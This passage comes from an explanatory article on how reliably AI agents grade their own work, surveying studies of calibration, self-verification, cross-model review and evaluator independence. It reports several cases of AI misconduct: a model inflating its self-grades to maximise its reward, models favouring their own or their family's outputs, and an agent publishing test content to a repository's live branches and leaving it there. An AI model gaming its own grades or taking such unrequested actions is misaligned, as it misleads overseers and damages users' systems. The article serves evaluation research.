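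This result doesn't rule out self-attribution bias in grading. Accepting a specific edit is easier than noticing an error unaided, and the sample was too small to exclude effects below about 13 points. The fresh reviewers were also different models, whose rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on the author's family. Comparing an author with a strict fresh reviewer could therefore hide the author's tendency to reject corrections.

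### Overconfidence in a fresh context

Moving an action to a new context removes the effect of its position, but the model can still rate it far too highly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. This agent started in a fresh context and received the patch as another agent's work. It could read the project's code but not run the tests.

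| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reviewing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

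All three reviewers overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points after seeing the patch, and their estimates hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones. The second finding is less precise because 100 tasks give wide confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the AUROC after review was 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so either reviewer might have been no better than chance.

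All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after reviewing the patch, although they had less information then. None of the differences is statistically significant. If the pattern is real, a plausible patch may distract the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, the agent that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, an exact setting name that it could not look up. After reading a tidy-looking patch, the reviewer gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

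Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The estimate fell by 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 points in those that failed, so a falling estimate did not predict failure.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether self-preference explained the overconfidence by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, which is partly justified because those patches succeeded more often. But all four estimates were far above the actual success rates, so using a judge from another model family would not have solved the problem.

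The near-chance AUROCs are far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues report for a new context. SWE-bench Pro tasks require larger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files, and the failures may be harder to see. A reader of the LessWrong post also questioned how informative the correctness ratings were, because most models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The 0.99 probably reflects the particular patches Khullar and colleagues used more than how well models review code in general.

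Overconfidence is common in other tests too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models that estimated their chances on command-line tasks before starting were overconfident by 13 points (GLM-5.2) to 41 points (Qwen3.5-9B). *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five agent benchmarks tested, with every method the paper used to ask for estimates.

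### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

A reviewer checking whether a patch is correct may look mainly for evidence that it is. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told some reviewers to search for bugs and gaps before giving a probability. In one task, a small, sensible-looking patch failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later step would drop the new field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

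The researchers measured calibration with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They grouped the predictions into bands by stated probability and averaged the gap between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in band $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar p_b$ is the average prediction and $\bar y_b$ is the share that succeeded. The bug-finding prompt reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

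When most patches fail, lower estimates will look better calibrated even if they don't distinguish successful patches from failed ones any better. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the prompt lowered estimates for each group.

| | Reduction for successes | Reduction for failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude | 8 points | 16 points |

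For GPT, the prompt only shifted the scale. The researchers got a much better result by leaving the prompt alone and applying *Platt scaling*, which passes each score $s$ through a fitted curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from episodes with known outcomes. Recalibrating with them reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01 but could not improve the order of the scores. A well-calibrated reviewer with an AUROC of 0.58 will give most patches a probability close to 35%, which is little help in deciding which to accept.

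For Gemini and Claude, the reductions were larger for failures than for successes, which suggests that looking for bugs revealed some real ones. The difference was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and 0.09), so a larger test might not confirm it.

A demanding review can also reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code when the prompt asked them to judge it, explain the verdict and propose a fix. It proposes running both the original code and the model's fix, and using the results to check the rejection. A team that adopts a bug-finding prompt should measure false fails as well as false passes.

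### When agents can run their own checks

The reviewers in Kaddour's study could only read, but the ten agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) could test their work as they went. Model judges located the point in each trajectory where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the environment at that point, scored it with the benchmark's official checker, and compared the score with the results of the agent's own checks.

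The agents almost always checked their work. Their checks passed 90% of the correct solutions and caught 61% of the wrong ones. As with closing reports, the checks were more reliable when they reported a problem. A solution was wrong 93% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when a check found none, partly because the agents' first solutions were usually wrong.

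For a pass-or-fail test, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here about 0.76. The advantage over the read-only reviewers is what one would expect if running code helps, but the tasks and models differ, so this does not prove that running code causes the advantage. These agents also judged their own work in the same conversation, so an agent can usefully check itself there if it can get new evidence.

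Data analysis offers fewer such checks, because the correct conclusion is often unknown. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.2-Codex, answer one yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. They ran each analysis 100 times with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as neutral column names. They then ran it 100 more times after shuffling every column separately, which destroys any real relationship between columns.

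A supervising agent read the code and conclusion from each run and estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at only 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most fell between 30 and 70, so the supervisor was hedging without distinguishing fragile results from stable ones. This test measures whether a conclusion is stable, and a stable conclusion can still be wrong. But if the supervisor cannot recognise an unstable result, its confidence is a poor reason to accept a conclusion, especially when the data contain nothing to find.

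### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train better estimates into a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B. The agent worked through household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. At every step it chose an action and stated its confidence $c$ that the whole episode would succeed. Part of its training reward was

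$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the episode eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average reward is highest when the agent states the true probability. If an episode has a 20% chance of success, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.35. In the main experiments, Hathidara also added small rewards for the correct format and for spreading out the estimates.

Across four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, with no loss of task success. Much of the improvement came from the model learning that success was rare. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful episodes.

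Training also made the agent's confidence at early steps a better predictor of whether the episode would succeed. For the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful episodes rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara had the agent attempt each task several times to find out what it had learned. Comparing different tasks shows whether the agent can recognise a hard task, while comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same task shows whether it can tell that a particular attempt is going wrong. Most of the gain was in recognising hard tasks. For attempts at the same task, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement.

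This distinction limits the method's use for adjudication. Knowing that a task is hard helps a team decide whether to give it to the agent, but an adjudicator has to decide whether one finished attempt succeeded, even when the same agent has both succeeded and failed at similar tasks. In a second text environment, TextWorld, training did improve the comparison between attempts during the first few steps, but the improvement faded over the full episode. Hathidara tested only small models in simple text environments, so a larger agent might learn more.

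Luo, Wei and colleagues trained a small model to check its own work. The small model worked until it had a complete solution, and a stronger model then tested and repaired that solution. The small model learned only from the stronger model's testing and repairs. This raised its success rate on command-line tasks by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model's size, but the result doesn't show how far anyone can trust the trained agent when its checks find no error.

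### Which remedy reaches which fault

| Remedy | Generous scale | Poor discrimination | Effect of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating on labelled episodes | Corrects it | No effect | Can correct the average, but not a changed order |
| Moving the action to a new context | No effect | Restores only what authorship took away | Removes most or all of it |
| Bug-finding prompt | Reduces it | May help some models | Not tested |
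| New evidence, such as test results | May help | Best prospect | Not tested separately |
| Training on outcomes | Corrects much of it | Helps mainly between tasks | Not tested |

Evidence from earlier episodes can also help. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates success from their recorded outcomes. On AppWorld, where a failed run often has no visible errors, this method had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the model's stated confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.85, depending on the model, and it beat a trained verifier in every case. Past outcomes may mainly indicate which tasks are hard, as in Hathidara's experiment, and they cannot confirm that a particular refund reached the customer's card.

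A team can diagnose the faults in its self-grader with one set of labelled episodes by the same agent. The model rates each episode twice, once as a follow-up question in the original conversation and once in a new context. If the average rating in the new context is well above the actual success rate, the model's ratings are too generous even without the original conversation. If the AUROC of those ratings is low, the judge needs better evidence or a more capable model. A difference between the two sets of ratings is mainly the effect of authorship, provided that the model sees the same evidence both times. If the new context leaves out tool results from the original conversation, the judge may do worse for lack of information, and the comparison will understate the bias.

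## How separate an adjudicator needs to be

Moving an agent's work to a new context hides who did it, but usually the same model still reads the same record. It may repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the refund policy, or miss a failed payment that the record doesn't show. A judge from another company would address the first kind of error and checking the payment ledger would address the second, at different costs.

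### Objections to self-grading

One objection to self-grading is that a model that misreads a task will misread it again when it checks the result. Suppose a shop's 30-day refund window runs from delivery, but the agent counts from the order date. It wrongly declines a refund, and a check based on the same reading approves the refusal.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated attempts share an error. Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each of 434 tasks in banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of the 1,692 claims compared, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. The attempts disagreed on the other 775 claims, and at least one attempt was right on 74% of those. Misreadings therefore often recur across attempts, but repeating the task also exposes many of them.

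*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in verdicts when 21 models checked answers to questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models that were better at answering the questions more often accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but had a slightly lower error rate on other families' answers. The difficulty of the questions, which Roytburg and colleagues controlled for, may explain part of this.

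A self-grade may also add no evidence, because no judge can recover information that is missing from the log. This matters less when the log contains the answer, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Checking a completed Sudoku grid, for example, takes far less work than solving the puzzle. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that models were typically better at choosing among several answers than at producing one.

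A further objection to self-grading is that a model trained with its own grade $g$, from 0 to 1, as the reward can earn the maximum for any answer by choosing $g = 1$. An honest grade earns less unless the answer is perfect. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this on two small models. When its own grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B came to grade its one-sentence news summaries at about 0.95, while their measured quality stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, quality was about 0.20.

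Some of the inflation did not depend on the reward. On summaries, grades exceeded the quality score by 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect on it. The 0.55 may be partly an artefact of the quality score, which measured word overlap with a reference summary and so would be low for a good summary in different words. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the answers are clear-cut, there was little or no inflation unless the grade was the reward. Hathidara's training avoided the incentive to inflate grades because the simulation supplied the outcome.

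### Incorporation bias

Self-grades can also contaminate the reference that evaluators use to test them. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that it arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard, and that it makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In one of the paper's examples, researchers tested how well scans detect a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from around the brain. The reference was the surgeon's decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding.

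In a constructed example, a team wants to know how reliable an agent's self-grades are. Of 100 refund episodes, 60 succeeded. The agent passes 54 of the 60 successes and 20 of the 40 failures. A reviewer who can see these grades copies half of them, right and wrong alike, and judges the other episodes correctly.

| | Correct reference | Reviewer's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 67 |
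| Successes that the agent passed | 54 | 64 |
| Failures | 40 | 33 |
| Failures that the agent failed | 20 | 23 |
| Agent's apparent sensitivity | 90% | 96% |
| Agent's apparent specificity | 50% | 70% |

By copying some of the agent's grades, the reviewer records ten of its false passes as successes and three of its false fails as failures. If the reviewer copied every grade, the agent's self-grading would seem perfect.

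Hiding the self-grades from the reviewer removes this bias, but it doesn't help when the agent and the reviewer rely on the same incomplete record. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, describe this problem in AI systems that detect inflammation around tooth roots. In 34 of the 44 studies they reviewed, the reference was either a person's reading of the same image or could not be determined. If a lesion doesn't show on an X-ray, both the person and the system will miss it. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people's readings of the same images, but only 47.9% against separate three-dimensional scans. Similarly, a blinded reviewer who reads the agent's chat log without opening the ledger will miss errors that appear only in the ledger.

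### What each kind of separation changes

| Change | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New context | Leniency towards the model's own earlier turn | Misreadings that recur; missing evidence |
| Different prompt | Faults that the original prompt gave no reason to look for | Limits of the model's ability; missing evidence |
| Another model of the same family | Some errors particular to one model | Errors from shared training; any preference for the family |
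| Another family | Preference for the agent's own family; some shared errors | Errors common to most models; missing evidence |
| Different evidence | False reports; actions missing from the log | Misreading of the new evidence; a wrong success condition |
| Another organisation | The developer's direct stake in the verdict | Dependence on the developer for access; ordinary mistakes |

Lu, Teehan and colleagues measure a checker's benefit by its *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 36 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, the gain is 36/66 − 0.40, or about 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it was from a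 different family.

This measure favours checks on weak models, since a model that is right 90% of the time leaves room for a gain of only 10 points. When a strong model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, so part of its advantage may be this room to improve. Strong models also tend to check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review had opposite effects on Claude and Codex, and similarly suggests that Claude may already have caught most of the errors a second reading could find.

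A different model can find different errors, but its ability matters too. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, extended the earlier experiment with 150 planted errors to reviewers from other companies. One review by a fresh Claude session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude sessions. But on the errors that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored slightly below a fresh Claude session reviewing Claude's own work.

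Even strong models from different families can be poor judges of each other. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed equal numbers of correct and incorrect code solutions written by all ten. The lenient reviewers, which included all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect solutions. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer's Youden's J exceeded 0.15, so correcting a pass rate for these errors would magnify any mistake in that rate nearly sevenfold.

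These reviewers had limited information. Even reviewers that can run code seldom do. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), reading and searching made up 75% of the review agents' activity and running code 8%, and many of the tasks they failed required knowledge from outside the change under review. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) counts a review only if the second model received the full material and returned a usable verdict, and a team should also confirm both.

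### New evidence or a new judge

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. The most successful changed both the judge and the evidence. Asking an agent to recheck its work at the end raised success on 31 Terminal-Bench tasks by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points on average, at up to 1.76 times the usual cost. A separate critic raised it by 5.9 to 9.5 points, at no more than 1.25 times the cost. The critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model that started in a fresh context and could run its own tests. In one task, the agent's search pattern missed any date that came before the internet address in a log line. The critic tested such a line, and the agent fixed the pattern.

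Sharing a family with an agent didn't stop the critic from helping it. Two of the seven agents belonged to the critic's family, and on Terminal-Bench they gained an average of about 15 points, compared with about 10 for the other five. On SWE-bench Verified, those two did not gain more than the others.

VeriHarness keeps the model fixed, which makes the effect of evidence easier to see. The same model makes the ten attempts and then checks them in fresh contexts, without the answer key. In one context, it investigates claims on which the attempts disagree. For example, if two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million and a third gives 120 million, it looks for the latest financial report. In another context, it looks for errors that all the attempts share, such as the wrong currency. In a third, it uses both sets of findings to choose the best attempt and revise it if needed.

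| Average score on five benchmarks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Model compares attempts in pairs, criterion by criterion | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Model picks one with access to the source files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and revises it | 53.4 | 56.1 |

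None of these gains came from a different model. Access to the files added 2.1 points for Gemini and 1.0 for Opus over just reading the attempts, but careful comparison without the files did about as well. VeriHarness added roughly another two points through its procedure and a library of human-written instructions on what to check. Removing the library lowered the final scores by 2.1 and 2.3 points, so some of the benefit came from human knowledge.

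Language models did at least part of the grading on four of the benchmarks, and on one of them Opus graded work that Opus had produced. On SpreadsheetBench 2, where a program compares the cells with a reference workbook, using VeriHarness to choose an attempt still raised Gemini's score by 4.2 points and Opus's by 3.3.

VeriHarness mostly failed to catch misreadings that Opus's attempts shared. When all ten attempts at a banking, law or consulting task gave the same answer, VeriHarness's choice scored only 0.6 points above their average, compared with 6.1 points when they disagreed. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error came in a later step.

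*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both to do the work and to evaluate it. The evaluator opens the resulting files and application records to see what the agent changed. Its findings guide changes to the instructions for both the work and the checks. The system makes six attempts over three rounds and submits the one it judges best.

| | AutomationBench (pass rate) | Banking (pass rate) | GDPval subset (rubric score) |
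|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Full method without active inspection | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Full method | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Active inspection accounts for 2.7 of the 14.7 points gained on AutomationBench, 3.5 of 14.4 on Banking and 1.9 of 11.6 on GDPval. These contributions are uncertain because each figure averages only three runs, but all three are positive. More attempts and better instructions account for much of the rest. When choosing from the same sets of six AutomationBench outputs, the revised evaluator picked outputs that passed 4.6 points more often than the initial evaluator's picks. A same-model judge can therefore choose better from the same outputs by learning what to inspect, without a change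 of model.

The evaluator can still misinterpret evidence. In one finance task, it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose an output that failed. The method also needs attempts that it can isolate and inspect, so it would be hard to use for irreversible payments.

### Improving work and certifying it

An agent that checks its own work can fix mistakes before anyone relies on the result. Self-grading, by contrast, assigns the disposition that other people will use. A check that misses half the errors can still improve the work, but passing it is poor evidence that the work is correct. In the verifier-gain example, the checker raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 55%, so 45% of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

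Both systems' results show the same difference. On VeriHarness's banking, law and consulting tasks, where the score is the share of tasks completed, 45% of the final results still failed with Gemini and more than half failed with Opus. On AutomationBench, 63% of the outputs that *Verify by Doing* submitted failed. VeriHarness returns a record of its checks and of the claims it could not settle, but it does not score each attempt.

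Before using an agent's self-grades as verdicts, a team would need to measure their error rates against labels from people who had not seen the grades. For a single refund, it is safer to list the agent's own tests as evidence and have a separate adjudicator check the ledger.

Self-checks can also damage the work. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' study, Kimi-K2.7-Code rechecked a code repository by publishing test content to its live branches, then left the content there and failed the task.

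### Defaults in evaluation software

A team can end up with self-grading without choosing it. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, in the Inspect documentation, the standard scorer uses the model named in its settings or, failing that, the model assigned to the "grader" role. If the team has specified neither, the model under test grades itself. With the role set to `ModelRole("grader", required=True)`, the scorer produces an error in that case.

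This default is especially risky in comparisons, because each model would judge itself and the most lenient model could rank highest. The standard scorer also shows the judge only the original request and the final answer unless the team asks for the full history. The judge may therefore grade an agent's closing report without seeing the trajectory or the end state.

Promptfoo's *About the Grader* lists GPT-5 as the default judge for its red-team scans, which test whether an application violates its intended behaviour. This default avoids self-grading unless the application also runs on GPT-5.

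### Independence from the developer

An outside organisation has no product of its own to defend, but may depend on the developer for access. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release and received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

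Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic has given evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access, while another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that they provide it with free computing and access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some METR staff also have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where the people with the necessary expertise have often worked with the companies they assess.

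Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and argued that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require them to.
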